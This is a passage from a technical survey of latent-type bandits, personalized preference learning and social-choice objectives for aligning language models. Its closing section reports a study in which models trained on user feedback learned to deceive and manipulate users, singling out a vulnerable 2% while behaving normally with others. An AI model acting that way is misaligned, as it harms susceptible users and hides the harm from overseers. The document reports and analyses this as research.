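Adaptive response choices biased the pooled success rates in the earlier two-round example, but they don't distort the inference about the user's type here. The assistant picks each response using only the record, so the probability of that choice is the same under every type and cancels out of Bayes' rule.

Suppose brief and thorough types are equally common, and each user picks their preferred style in 73% of comparisons. Since 0.73/0.27 is about e, each choice of a brief answer multiplies the odds that the user is the brief type by about 2.7, and each choice of a thorough answer divides them by the same factor. The odds therefore depend only on the difference between the number of brief and thorough choices. When that difference is three, the assistant is σ(3) ≈ 95% sure of the type.

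| Acceptable error | Labels needed if the number is fixed in advance | Average number if the assistant stops at a sufficient lead |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11 | 6 |
| 1% | 23 | 11 |

Weaker preferences require many more labels. If the reward gap between the styles is 0.2 instead of 1, users pick their favorite only 55% of the time. The assistant then needs one style to lead by 15 choices to be 95% sure of the user's type, which takes 136 comparisons on average.

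Each comparison shows the user one answer they did not want, which gives a dueling regret of 0.5 if the wrong style counts as a loss of 1. In a session of 24 questions, an assistant that stops comparing at a lead of three and then shows only the favored style loses about 3.8 on average. Most of that loss comes from the comparisons, and the rest comes from the 5% of users whose type it gets wrong. An assistant that never learns the type loses 12. Over 10,000 questions, it is better to wait for a lead of nine, and the expected loss is about 11. Over a million questions, the best rule of this kind loses about 16, so the loss grows only logarithmically with the number of questions, T.

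Ratings can identify the user's type with even less regret. In an example from Maillard and Mannor, three responses please 20%, 60% and 80% of users of one type, and 80%, 10% and 50% of users of the other. An assistant that believes the user is of the first type shows the third response. If the belief is right, this is the best response, and its ratings keep testing the belief without adding regret, because the two types like it at different rates. *Latent Preference Bandits* notes that regret can stay below a constant however long learning continues, when the learner knows every average reward and these averages differ between types. Comparisons don't allow the same test, because comparing two responses in the favored style reveals nothing about the user's type.

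The test also fails if both types like the displayed response equally. Suppose users of the first type like the first response 20% of the time and users of the second type like it 90% of the time, while both types like the third response 80% of the time. An assistant that believes the user is of the first type would show the third response, and it could never learn from the ratings that it was wrong. Maillard and Mannor avoid this by acting on the plausible type with the highest expected reward. Their learner starts with the first response, which the user may like 90% of the time, and soon finds out if the rate is only 20%. Its regret grows like log T.

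Hong and colleagues prove a bound that holds even when types are hard to tell apart. Their algorithm, mUCB, chooses the most promising type that is still plausible and shows that type's best response. It drops a type once the rewards fall too far short of what the type's table predicts. With |S| types and noise parameter σ, its regret over n rounds is at most

3|S| + 2σ√(6|S| n log n).

The benchmark always shows the best response for the user's true type. The bound does not depend on the number of responses, and it holds even when the tables are as complicated as a neural network. For two types and σ = 1/2, the bound is about 1,057 after 10,000 rounds. The loss in the earlier example is much smaller, at 11, because its types are easy to distinguish.

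Errors in the tables are more serious. If every average reward in them is within ε of the truth, a version of the algorithm that allows for this adds 2nε to its regret bound over n rounds. With ε = 0.05, that is 1,000 over 10,000 rounds. Hong and colleagues show that a linear term is unavoidable in the worst case, because an error larger than the gap between two responses can make it impossible to tell which is better. Maillard and Mannor prove that regret can be linear even with correct tables if the number of types grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

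### When a fixed type is the right model

In *Leveraging Offline Data in Linear Latent Bandits*, Kausik, Tan and Tewari (2024) ask when it is reasonable to assume that a user has a fixed type. They answer by extending a theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti. Under that theorem, if every reordering of an endless sequence of coin flips is equally likely, the sequence behaves as if someone drew a coin from a bag and then flipped it repeatedly.

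A user's reactions also depend on what the assistant shows, so the new theorem has two conditions:

1. **Coherence.** The reward for a response in a given round does not depend on what the assistant shows in other rounds.
2. **Exchangeability.** Showing the same responses in a different order reorders the rewards but does not otherwise change their joint distribution.

Any process without contexts that meets both conditions is a latent bandit, meaning that a random type is fixed from the start and the rewards are independent given that type. Kausik, Tan and Tewari also prove a version with contexts, such as the user's questions.

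A developer can test whether user types are fixed by comparing how users react to a thorough answer at the start of a session and after three long answers. If the reactions differ, a fixed type cannot explain them. *Non-Stationary Latent Bandits* (2020) handles types that change over time. The theorem does not limit the number of types, so every user could have their own, and a learner would then gain nothing from other users' data.

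### Learning the types while serving users

A new service has no reward tables, so it has to learn both the types and which users belong to them. *Optimal Algorithms for Latent Bandits with Cluster Structure* (Pal, Suggala and colleagues, 2023) compares the regret from each part. The paper considers N users in C clusters and M possible responses. Users in the same cluster have the same average rewards, and a random user arrives in each round. Regret is measured against showing every user their best response.

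The table gives the regret rates, without constants or logarithms, for 10,000 users, 1,000 responses, four clusters and a million rounds, or about 100 rounds per user.

| What the learner knows | Regret rate | Total | Average per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is in each cluster | √(MCT) | 63,000 | 0.06 |
| Each cluster's rewards | √(NCT) | 200,000 | 0.20 |
| Neither, but it uses the clusters | √((M + N)CT) | 210,000 | 0.21 |
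| Neither, and it treats users separately | √(MNT) | 3.2 million | No useful limit |

When users greatly outnumber responses, most of the effort goes into working out which cluster each user belongs to. Learning the rewards adds only about 5% in this example, because all the users in a cluster share that work.

Pal and colleagues reach the combined rate, for a constant number of clusters, with an algorithm called LATTICE. It works in phases that get longer and longer:

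1. Each user in a group receives random responses from the group's list of remaining candidates.
2. The algorithm estimates the missing ratings by matrix completion, which fills gaps in a table by assuming that a few patterns explain all its rows.
3. It splits the group if the estimates show that its users differ, and removes responses that are clearly worse for everyone in a new group.
4. When a group has only a few candidates left, the algorithm runs an ordinary bandit method on them.

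Choosing at random within a phase keeps a user's latest ratings from affecting what that user sees next, just as the frozen stages did for changing states. LATTICE does not require a minimum difference between clusters, whereas earlier methods usually needed clearly separated clusters or had higher regret. It does require that no small set of users or responses contains most of the information in the table.

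A real account may not fit into one cluster, for example if several people share a television account. *Low-rank Bandits with Latent Mixtures* (Gopalan, Maillard and Zaki, 2016) models each account as its own mixture of C types. At the start of each short session, one type is drawn from the mixture and stays fixed for at least three recommendations. The learner knows which account is active, but not which type.

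In some sessions, the learner chooses all recommendations at random and multiplies the ratings of two or three consecutive items. The average product for items a, a′ and a″ is

Σ_z (share of type z) × r_z(a) × r_z(a′) × r_z(a″).

These products show which tastes occur together, and tensor decomposition uses them to estimate each type's rewards. Three ratings per session are enough for this, just as three labels per user on the same pair were enough to identify two types. In the remaining sessions, the learner treats the estimated rewards as features and runs a linear bandit for each account to find that account's mixture of types.

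With A items, B accounts, C user types and T rounds, regret is of order C√(BT) log T, compared with √(ABT) for learning about each account separately. For three types and 200 items, the first rate is about a fifth of the second, ignoring logarithmic factors. Regret is measured against showing each account the item that is best on average for its mixture of types. If a parent and a child share an account, a learner with no regret might therefore always recommend a film that suits only the parent.

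Errors in the estimated features normally add up over time, which is why an earlier method had regret of order T^(4/5). Gopalan and colleagues prove that small enough errors at most double the later regret. The learner may take extremely long to reach that accuracy, because the number of sessions their proof requires contains a factor of A⁹, or about 5 × 10²⁰ for 200 items. Their simulation with 200 items, three types and 20 accounts showed no such delay, so the learner probably needs far fewer sessions than the proof requires. The learner does need to know which account is active, however. According to the paper, the regret bound for an earlier method without account identifiers grows linearly with the number of rounds.

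### Learning the types from old data

A company with records of past users can learn about types before it meets a new user. Kausik, Tan and Tewari assume that rewards are linear in d_A known features and that users' weights vary in only d_K directions. Tastes can then vary continuously, as they seemed to in the Arena data. Once the learner has found these few directions from the records, it only has to search along them for a new user.

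The SOLD method divides each past user's record into odd and even rounds and estimates the user's weights from each half. Both estimates are noisy, but their noise is independent, so it cancels on average when the method multiplies them. SOLD then averages the products over many users and corrects for responses that a short record doesn't include, which gives the directions in which tastes vary. This works even when each user's record is far too short to estimate their weights accurately.

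This only works if the old system did not use the hidden type. Suppose human agents ran the old service, knew each customer's taste and always gave the right style. The log then contains satisfied customers who saw only brief answers and satisfied customers who saw only thorough ones. The same log would result if everyone liked both styles and the agents chose between them at random. Kausik, Tan and Tewari prove the stronger result that two populations can produce identical logs, even with unlimited users and records, although the best response in one earns nothing in the other. The same problem arises if contexts depend on the user's type or on each other. Randomized trials and A/B tests avoid it, but logs from a system that already personalizes its answers may not.

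With records from N past users, their algorithm LOCAL-UCB has regret for a new user of order

min( d_A√T, d_K√T × (1 + √(d_A T / (d_K N))) ),

up to logarithmic factors and constants that measure how well the old data cover responses and tastes. The benchmark is the best response for this particular user. For 50 features, two directions and 5,000 past users, the rate is about 205 after 1,000 rounds, compared with 1,581 without the old data. The advantage shrinks as the new user stays longer and disappears after about 115,000 rounds, because small errors in the learned directions keep adding up.

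LOCAL-UCB is too slow to run in practice. A practical version, ProBALL-UCB, searches only along the learned directions at first and switches to all features once the estimated regret from errors in those directions becomes too high. In a test on data from MovieLens, a film-rating site, with 200 features and 18 directions, it never did worse than a standard linear bandit. The algorithms of Hong and colleagues, with the same users grouped into 18 types, did slightly better at first but typically had linear regret later because many users did not match any type. The ratings in this test came from a model fitted to the real ones, so actual users might fit the 18 directions less well.

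### Types that determine only an ordering

Two users can agree on which responses are best and still rate them differently. One gives five stars freely, while the other rarely gives more than three. If each type were defined by a full table of rewards, these users would count as different types. *Latent Preference Bandits* avoids this by letting a type determine only the order of the responses, so each user can have their own rating scale. Carlsson, Mwai and Johansson (2026), in *Latent Order Bandits*, relax this further to a partial order, in which a type may leave some pairs of responses unranked.

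Their algorithm, lobUCB, keeps a confidence interval for the current user's average rating of each response. It rules out a type when the intervals contradict its order. For example, if a type ranks brief answers first and the user's brief ratings are clearly below their thorough ratings, the user cannot have that type. The algorithm then considers only responses that could be best under one of the remaining types. With k responses and m types, regret is of order

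σ√( min(k, m) × T log T ).

The benchmark is the response that this user rates highest on average.

The order improves this worst-case bound only slightly. *Latent Preference Bandits* points out that a learner could keep only the responses that are best for at least one type, ignore the rest of every order, and run an ordinary bandit algorithm. Its regret would then scale as √(min(k, m) T). The learner also cannot achieve constant regret, because it still has to estimate each user's ratings.

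In practice, the rest of the order can make a user's type much easier to identify. Two random orders of ten responses differ by a single swap only about 1 time in 80,000, so almost any two types disagree about many responses. Both papers therefore also propose sampling methods that use every rating as evidence, though neither method has a regret bound. For each possible order, the methods find the average ratings that best fit the data while keeping that order, and they give more weight to orders that fit better.

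Carlsson and colleagues tested their algorithms on 100 MovieLens users, with 19 film genres as the possible actions. When they adjusted each user's average ratings to match one of 60 orderings of the genres, their sampling method had the lowest regret over 4,000 rounds. The version of Hong and colleagues' algorithm that samples types from the belief had linear regret, because users with the same ordering had different rating scales. With the original averages, which violated about seven of the assumed rankings per user, the order-based methods also had a small permanent loss. They still beat all the alternatives over the first 500 rounds, which is more ratings than most users would give.

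### When a session has several steps

The problem becomes much harder when responses affect what happens next and the learner does not know the types. In a latent Markov decision process, one of M types is drawn at the start of each session and stays fixed throughout. Each type has its own rewards and its own rule for how the conversation moves between visible states. The goal is to learn a policy that gathers evidence about the type during the session and uses it.

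Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2021), in *RL for Latent MDPs*, prove that finding a policy within ε of the best can require at least of order

(SA/M)^M / ε²

sessions, where S is the number of visible states and A the number of actions. In their hard case, only one sequence of M actions earns a reward, and only with one of the types. Every other sequence earns nothing and gives no hint about which actions were right. The exponent is the number of types, so this differs from the earlier combination lock, whose difficulty grew with the length of the session.

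Mixing user types can hide the clues that distinguish them. Suppose a session has two answers, each chosen from ten options, and two types of user are equally common. The first type always likes one particular first answer and one particular second answer, while the second type never likes either. Users of both types like every other answer with probability 1/2. Averaged over all users, each of the 20 answers therefore pleases exactly half of them, so ratings of single answers can't show which two distinguish the types.

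Knowing the special answers still helps. An assistant that knows them gives the special first answer. If the user likes it, the assistant gives the special second answer, which the user is certain to like. If not, it gives any other second answer. This pleases the user 1.25 times per session on average, compared with 1 for an assistant that doesn't know them. But a learner can find the special answers only by noticing that a user's two ratings always match when both answers are special. If only one is special, the ratings are unrelated, so the learner has to search through 100 pairs.

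*Reward-Mixing MDPs with a Few Latent Contexts are Learnable* (Kwon, Efroni and colleagues, 2022) extends this idea to longer sequences. In reward-mixing processes, types differ in what they like but share the same rule for the next visible state. With M types, one can hide the clue in a sequence whose length is of order √M, so that any shorter part of it looks like coin flips. Learning then requires at least (SA)^(Ω(√M)) / ε² sessions, where the exponent Ω(√M) grows at least in proportion to √M.

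The same paper gives an algorithm that needs of order

(SA)^d / ε² sessions, with d = min(2M − 1, H),

where H is the session length, apart from further factors that depend on H, d and the number of possible ratings. It measures how often combinations of up to d ratings occur together in a session. It then looks for any set of types that reproduces these frequencies and uses the best policy for that set. The number 2M − 1 also appeared earlier, as the number of unknown shares and win rates for M types on one pair of responses.

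The learner may find the wrong types and still serve users well. Different sets of types can produce the same ratings under every policy, and the paper proves that the learner does not need to tell such sets apart, because a policy earns the same reward under each of them.

With ten states, ten actions and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about a million sessions for two equally common types, for which the paper shows that d = 2 is enough. It gives 100 million for two types with unknown shares and a trillion for three types. The algorithm must also search over all possible sets of types, and no fast way to do this is known. These results count sessions until the learner has a good policy and do not bound regret. A learner that explored first and then kept the resulting policy would have regret of order T^(2/3), multiplied by a factor that grows quickly with the number of types.

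Extra information can remove the exponential cost. If the learner finds out each user's type at the end of the session, for example from a short survey, the algorithm in *RL for Latent MDPs* has regret of order

HS√(MAN),

where N is the total number of actions over all sessions. For two types, ten states, ten actions and sessions of six steps, this is about 660,000 over a million sessions, out of a possible 6 million. The benchmark does not know the type in advance either. It is the best policy that reacts to everything in the session so far, including ratings, or as close to it as the learner's planning method can get.

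The learner can also infer the type from the session itself if the types are different enough. The paper gets the same regret rate under three conditions:

- For any two types, every action in every state leads to clearly different distributions of ratings and next states. The total difference in probabilities must be at least δ.
- Sessions are long enough, with a length of order 1/δ⁴ times logarithmic factors.
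- The learner starts with a fairly accurate model of each type.

The first condition is strict, because a single answer that two types like equally violates it. The second is demanding when types are similar, since 1/δ⁴ is 10,000 for δ = 0.1. The third, a good starting model, mattered in simulations with seven types, 15 states, three actions and 30 steps. A learner that started from a good model did as well as one that was told the types afterwards, but with a poor starting model it settled on the wrong types and a worse policy. The paper's method for finding a good starting model requires further conditions, including that short sequences of observations are enough to distinguish the types.

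### Inferring a user's type with a language model

A language model can produce far too many responses for a reward table, and developers rarely have a list of types. Variational preference learning, which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns a replacement for both from comparisons grouped by user. One network, the encoder, reads a few of a user's comparisons and outputs a normal distribution over a short vector z, which represents the user's tastes. A second network predicts the reward of a response from the response and z. Training maximizes

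average log probability of the user's choices given z − β × KL(encoder's distribution, prior distribution).

The first term favors vectors that predict the user's choices. The second keeps the encoder close to the prior, which describes users in general, unless the choices are informative enough to justify moving away. The encoder therefore roughly applies Bayes' rule, turning a few labels into an approximate belief about the user without retraining for each new user. A few labels can be enough when users fall into distinct groups, but continuous tastes, like those estimated from Arena, need more.

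Like SOLD, the method needs data grouped by user, and it can give wrong results when the logs come from a system that had already adapted to its users. Bradley–Terry rewards can also have different scales for different values of z, which makes it harder to train one policy for all users. Variational preference learning addresses this by rescaling the rewards, while order-based bandits avoid it by not assuming a common scale.

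*Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation* (Liu, Ghaffari and colleagues, 2025) gives a guarantee for a simpler model. Each user has a vector of weights on known features and chooses between options according to a Bradley–Terry model, and users in the same cluster have the same weights. The learner has a fixed log of comparisons and must choose well for one test user. It estimates every user's weights, finds users who seem similar to the test user, and refits the weights on their combined data.

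The resulting policy falls short of the best one for the test user by at most order

√d × (1 + γ√n) / √λ.

Here d is the number of features, γ is how different two users can be and still count as similar, and n is the number of comparisons that come from users who have different weights. λ is the amount of information in the direction that the combined data cover worst.

Suppose combining data increases λ by a factor of 25. If all the added users share the test user's weights, the bound is five times smaller than with the test user's data alone. But if γ is 0.1 and 10,000 of the comparisons come from users with different weights, the numerator becomes 11 times larger, and the bound is 2.2 times larger than without combining. A stricter γ reduces this risk but leaves fewer users to learn from.

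The learner can also ask the test user for extra comparisons. Liu and colleagues choose pairs of responses that provide information in the directions the log covers worst. When the log is very uneven, one such comparison can be as informative as d logged ones.

Both versions were tested on synthetic data and on Reddit TL;DR, a data set of forum-post summaries with human preferences. The table shows how much smaller the shortfall was than with other methods.

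| Method | Compared with | Reduction in shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Log only | Grouping users with k-means, a standard clustering method | 61% |
| Log only | Grouping users with a version of DBSCAN, another clustering method | 80% |
| 20% of the log, then 500 chosen comparisons | Chosen comparisons without the combined log | 88% |
| 20% of the log, then 500 chosen comparisons | The same log and randomly chosen comparisons | 58% |

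Neither this method nor variational preference learning has a regret bound. The guarantee by Liu and colleagues covers only the final policy, so their analysis does not count regret from the 500 extra comparisons. In a deployed assistant, the test user would have to read both answers in each one. If each comparison had a dueling regret of 0.5, as in the brief-and-thorough example, the total regret would be 250. A user who asked 24 questions per session would need 21 sessions to complete all the comparisons.

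## Whose values does a learner with low regret serve?

The choice of benchmark determines whose preferences count, and that choice is harder when a compromise is available. Suppose an assistant can give response A, which suits users of type 1, response B, which suits users of type 2, or response C, a compromise such as a brief answer followed by more detail.

| Response | Reward for type 1 (70% of users) | Reward for type 2 (30% of users) | Average |
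|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Always showing the majority's favorite has no expected regret against the best single response, as in the earlier example with two styles. But over 10,000 rounds with new random users, about 3,000 type 2 users get nothing. C does the most for whichever type is worse off. The next table compares the options over those rounds.

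| What the assistant shows | Reward of the worst-off type | Regret against the best single response | Regret against each type's favorite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0 | 0 | 3,000 |
| Always C | 0.6 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Each type's favorite | 1 | −3,000 | 0 |

A tighter regret bound does not help type 2. If a learner cannot tell the types apart, its expected regret against the best single response rises by 0.1 each time it shows C. If its regret is 100, it can have shown C at most 1,000 times.

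### Four possible objectives

Maximizing average reward gives every user equal weight. Someone who did not yet know their type would expect 0.7 from A and 0.6 from C, so even people who turn out to be type 2 might have agreed to A in advance. Shirali and colleagues' argument that consistent rules must be weighted sums also supports using the average. The main objection is that types are fixed, so the same people lose every time and never share in type 1's gains.

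The max-min objective maximizes the reward of the worst-off type, which selects C. Minimizing the largest regret of any type, as Chidambaram and colleagues do, also selects C. Max-min protects minorities, but it does not account for group size. If type 2 were one user in a thousand, max-min would still select C, and the other 999 users would lose 0.4 each so that one user could gain 0.6.

A per-type benchmark avoids the conflict by comparing the assistant with a policy that gives each type its preferred output. The assistant then has to learn each user's type, which requires labels and sacrifices some reward. This benchmark can't be used when everyone must get the same output, for example when a developer releases one model with one default style.

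A win-rate objective selects the response, or random mix of responses, that no alternative beats in more than half of comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A beats C in 52.5% of comparisons and B in 59.2%, so A wins here too. This objective is appealing because comparisons identify win rates without any assumption about how strongly people feel. But it can favor a narrow majority with little at stake. Suppose type 1 makes up only 55% of users, and everyone always picks the response they value more. A still beats C 55% of the time, although C now has the higher average reward, 0.6 against 0.55.

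### Comparing rewards between people

Average reward makes sense only if a reward of 1 means the same for both types. If type 2 users cared twice as much about everything, their rewards for A, B and C would be 0, 2 and 1.2, and C would have the highest average. If they cared four times as much, B would have the highest average.

A Bradley–Terry learner infers this scale from how consistently people choose. A user who picks their favorite 99% of the time appears to care more than one who picks theirs 73% of the time. But the difference could also come from attention or experience, and the learner cannot tell which from comparisons alone.

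Max-min also depends on each user's zero point, which comparisons do not reveal. If type 2 users' values were all 1 higher than in the table, the worst-off type would get 1 from A and 0.6 from C, so max-min would select A.

Some rules lie between the average and the minimum. Park and colleagues combine the rewards r₁, …, r_N of N users for a response into

(1/α) log( (1/N) Σ exp(α rᵢ) ),

which approaches the average as α approaches zero and the minimum as α falls toward minus infinity. In the example, the rule selects A until α falls below about −0.87, and then selects C. Adding the same amount to everyone's rewards does not affect the choice, but changing the unit can. At α = −0.5 the rule selects A, and if every reward doubles it selects C.

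*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) uses a family of rules with the opposite property. Its main example is Nash welfare, the geometric mean of the groups' rewards. Doubling all rewards, or even one group's rewards, leaves the choice unchanged, but adding a constant can alter it. With the two types weighted by size, Nash welfare selects C in the example. If we add 1 to every reward, A scores 2^0.7 × 1^0.3 ≈ 1.62 and C scores 1.6, so Nash welfare selects A instead. Zhong and colleagues therefore fix the constant in advance, and they note that another constant could lead to a different policy.

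A policy can also randomize. With the original rewards and the same weights, the randomized policy with the highest Nash welfare shows A a quarter of the time and C otherwise. Type 1 then gets an average reward of 0.7 and type 2 an average of 0.45. Zhong and colleagues' guarantees for Nash welfare cover only policies that do not randomize.

### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, apply the max-min objective to language models. They first prove what they call an impossibility result for training on a single reward model. It concerns the gap between the resulting policy and the best policy for one group, measured by that group's reward minus the KL penalty. The gap is at least of order

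ε(1 − s) / c²,

where s is the group's share of the population and c is the strength of the penalty. With two groups, ε is the distance between their choice probabilities. The bound therefore grows as a group becomes smaller or more unusual. The formula also contains constants for the features and for the smoothness of the objective.

The theorem assumes that rewards are linear in known features and that a single reward model can reproduce the population's win rates. The second assumption usually fails with three or more responses. The two inequalities in the proof sketch also combine to give the square of ε(1 − s), so the gap may be smaller than the theorem states when this product is small.

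The word "impossibility" can also mislead, because the result compares a shared policy with a separate best policy for each group. No shared policy can match that standard when groups want different things. In the three-response example, the max-min policy shows C and falls 0.4 short of the best policy for each type.

Their algorithm has two stages:

1. It learns the groups and their reward models much as EM-DPO learns types, but assigns each annotator wholly to the best-fitting group.
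2. It finds the group with the lowest expected reward under the current policy, updates the policy to raise that group's reward, and repeats.

In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of the preference data favored positive movie reviews and 20% favored short ones. Training on a single reward model produced positive but long reviews. The max-min policy produced reviews that were both positive and short. These two goals are compatible, so the test does not show what happens when one group can gain only at another's expense.

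A larger test used a 7-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4 simulating annotators with opposing tastes. As the ratio of majority to minority users rose from 1:1 to 10:1, a single reward model's accuracy on the minority's choices fell from 70.4% to 42.0%, which is worse than guessing. Its accuracy on the majority's choices rose from 66.8% to 71.6%.

The next table shows how often GPT-4, judging by the minority's tastes, preferred each trained model's answers to those of the original model.

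| Data set | Max-min | Single reward, equal groups | Single reward, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60.0% | 52.0% | 45.1% |
| Second | 56.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| Third | 55.6% | 52.6% | 45.0% |

The majority's win rates stayed between 54% and 58% in all of these cases. The max-min method appears to have trained on equal groups, so the middle column is the fairest comparison. The gains in that column are between 2 and 8 percentage points. With only 50 evaluation prompts, a single win rate has a standard error of about 7 points. It is encouraging that the gains are all positive, but the test is too small to measure their size precisely.

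The zero-point problem remains as well, because the second stage has to decide which group is worst off.

### Learning each group's rewards before combining them

Zhong and colleagues argue that pooling comparisons makes an ethical decision without anyone noticing. Suppose half the users value three responses at 1, 0.5 and 0, while the other half value them at 0, 0.5 and 1. Every pair is then tied in the pooled data, and nothing marks the middle response as a compromise. If the learner keeps the groups' labels separate, Nash welfare or max-min selects the middle response, and both groups get 0.5. (Flipping a coin between the extremes would also give both groups 0.5 on average, but any single answer would leave one group with nothing.)

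Their learner knows which group supplied each comparison. It assumes that rewards depend linearly on d known features, and that the groups' weights vary in only r shared directions. For each group it keeps a set of plausible rewards, then chooses the policy with the highest welfare under the least favorable rewards in those sets. With M groups and n comparisons from each, the policy's Nash welfare falls short of the best by at most order

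√( (r² + d r² log d / M + log(M/δ)) / n )

with probability at least 1 − δ, multiplied by a factor for how well the data cover the best policy's responses.

Sharing directions helps most when there are many groups. With 1,000 features, three directions, 1,000 groups and δ = 0.05, the sum in the numerator is about 81. It would be about 1,000 if each group were fitted separately, so sharing cuts the comparisons needed for a given accuracy by a factor of about 12. However, the theorem's guarantee applies only when n is much larger than d, so each group must supply well over 1,000 comparisons.

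Park and colleagues cover both shared and personalized policies. A shared model learns k useful features from everyone's comparisons, and each user has their own weights on those features. The shortfall of a personalized policy then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons per user. They also prove that no method can improve on order √(k/n). The upper bound on the shortfall requires that users' tastes vary in all k directions and that the data have good coverage.

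Training a model for every user is expensive, so Park and colleagues also analyze training one model per cluster of users. Using more clusters reduces the bias from grouping unlike people but leaves less data for each cluster. The statistical part of their bound shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of comparisons per user, so halving that part takes 16 times as many comparisons.

These results all concern the final policy learned from a fixed data set, so they don't measure the reward that users lose while the system collects its comparisons.

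### How much average reward comparisons can lose

Even a developer who has decided to maximize average reward may be unable to do so. Gölz and colleagues measure the loss by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best possible average reward to the average reward of a policy learned from unlimited comparisons. As in their analysis of the Borda winner, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and choices are less random when β is larger.

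They prove that when each user gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

In their construction, win rates don't reveal which response is best. With β = 5, for example, suppose about 20% of users value one special response at 1 and all others at 0. The remaining 80% value the special response at 0 and every other response at 0.1. The special response has an average reward of about 0.20, and the others have 0.08. But every pair of responses is tied, because the minority's strong preference and the majority's weak one cancel in the win rates. A learner with 100 responses can only guess which one is special, so it loses about 1,180 in total reward over 10,000 rounds.

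Nash learning from human feedback reaches this limit. The method, which is unrelated to Nash welfare, pursues the win-rate objective by looking for a Nash equilibrium policy. The proof needs only one inequality for rewards u and v between 0 and 1:

σ(β(u − v)) − 1/2 ≤ β(u/4 − ℓv), where ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β.

The equilibrium policy wins at least half of its comparisons with the policy with the highest average reward. Averaging the inequality over users and responses therefore shows that the equilibrium policy's average reward is at least 4ℓ times that policy's.

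| β | Chance of picking a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Guarantee for Nash learning | Known guarantee for the Borda winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 92% of the best average | 85% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 39% | 16% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 20% | 4% |

More consistent choices make the guarantee worse, because a learner can infer how strongly people feel only from the noise in their choices. With several comparisons per user, a method that links them may avoid this limit. But Gölz and colleagues show that the limit still applies to any rule that assigns no more than an equal share of the probability to a response that loses to every other response. Most familiar voting rules meet that condition.

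Nash learning's guarantee also holds when the policy can move only a limited distance from a reference policy, whereas ordinary RLHF can then lose a factor that grows exponentially with β. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) traces this exponential loss to a mismatch between the distribution of responses in the comparison data and that of the reference policy. The paper studies RLHF in which the developer clips extreme fitted rewards. In a representative case, distortion is of order βB up to logarithmic factors, where B bounds the logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions. When the distributions match, distortion is of order β, the best possible rate up to a constant.

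The practical lesson is to compare responses that the reference policy actually gives. An adaptive learner can gradually stop doing this as more of its pairs come from its newer policies. If those pairs include some response 100 times as often as the reference policy gives it, B is at least log 100 ≈ 4.6.

Average reward can still be high when the outcome is one-sided. Kim, Zhang and colleagues show this in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) with two responses and two groups, split 51% to 49%. Both RLHF and Nash learning always give the response that the 51% prefer, unless a penalty prevents it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes how policy optimization magnifies such small gaps. In the three-response example, a fit to A's 52.5% win rate over C gives a reward gap of only 0.10. If the reference policy gives A and C equally often, and the trained policy weights each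 response by exp(10 × reward), A gets 73% of their combined probability. With a factor of 100 instead of 10, C's share falls almost to zero.

Kim and colleagues propose representing groups in proportion to their size. Showing A to a random 70% of users and B to the rest would give type 1 an average of 0.7 and type 2 an average of 0.3. This is proportional, but the overall average is 0.58, below the 0.6 that everyone gets from C.

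### When users try to steer the result

So far, users have reported their preferences honestly. If they know how the learner combines feedback, some can gain by exaggerating. In the three-response example, an honest type 2 user picks C over A about 65% of the time. If all type 2 users picked C every time, A's win rate against C would fall from 52.5% to 41.9%, and C would become the winner.

Rules that protect the worst-off can give a single person even more power. In an example from Park and colleagues, labelers state how much probability the model should give to each of two answers. One labeler wants 60% on the first answer, and everyone else wants 20%. The rule takes the lowest probability that anyone gives to each answer and rescales the two numbers to sum to 1. Honest reports produce 33% for the first answer. By claiming to want 87%, the one labeler can raise the result to the 60% they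 actually want, however many others disagree. With a plain average of 100 reports, that labeler could raise the result by at most 0.4 percentage points.

Park and colleagues prevent this with payments adapted from auction theory. Each person pays for the loss that their report causes to others. Suppose seven type 1 users and three type 2 users report their rewards, and the assistant picks the response with the highest total. If everyone is honest, the totals are 7 for A, 3 for B and 6 for C, so A wins and nobody pays anything. If one type 2 user claims to value C at 3 instead of 0.6, C's total rises to 8.4, so C wins and that user gains 0.6. But the other nine users get a total of 5.4 from C, when they would have had 7 from A. The user pays the difference of 1.6 and ends up worse off than by being honest.

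The guarantee assumes that users trade money against the model's behavior at a fixed rate, and that the developer can charge them. Park and colleagues suggest that a regulator might charge users through taxes, or a company through its payments to labelers. Neither seems practical for a public chatbot whose users click on the answers they like.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) considers labelers who want to influence the final policy, not just the estimated rewards. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their own welfare rules can give labelers a reason to report dishonestly, and that encouraging honest reports trades off against maximizing welfare.

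### When feedback does not measure value

Every benchmark above assumes that the reward behind the feedback measures what is good for the user. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when users can be led to approve of bad answers. They used reinforcement learning to train language models on feedback from simulated users, in settings that resembled practical chatbot use. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users to get positive feedback. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

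Personalizing by hidden type can harm users. Suppose all users give honest answers a thumbs-up 60% of the time. The 2% of users who are susceptible to manipulation give manipulative answers a thumbs-up 90% of the time, while the rest do so only 10% of the time. The best single policy is to answer honestly. But against a per-type benchmark, an honest assistant has a regret of 0.3 in each round with a susceptible user, or 60 over 10,000 rounds. To reach zero regret, the assistant must manipulate those users. Replacing an average benchmark with a per-type one therefore protects minorities only if their feedback reflects their interests.

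The harm would barely show up in overall statistics, because 98% of conversations would look normal. Williams and Carroll used simulated users, so their experiments show what this kind of training can produce, but not how often it does so in deployed systems. They also tried further safety training and filtering by another language model, which helped in some settings and backfired in others.

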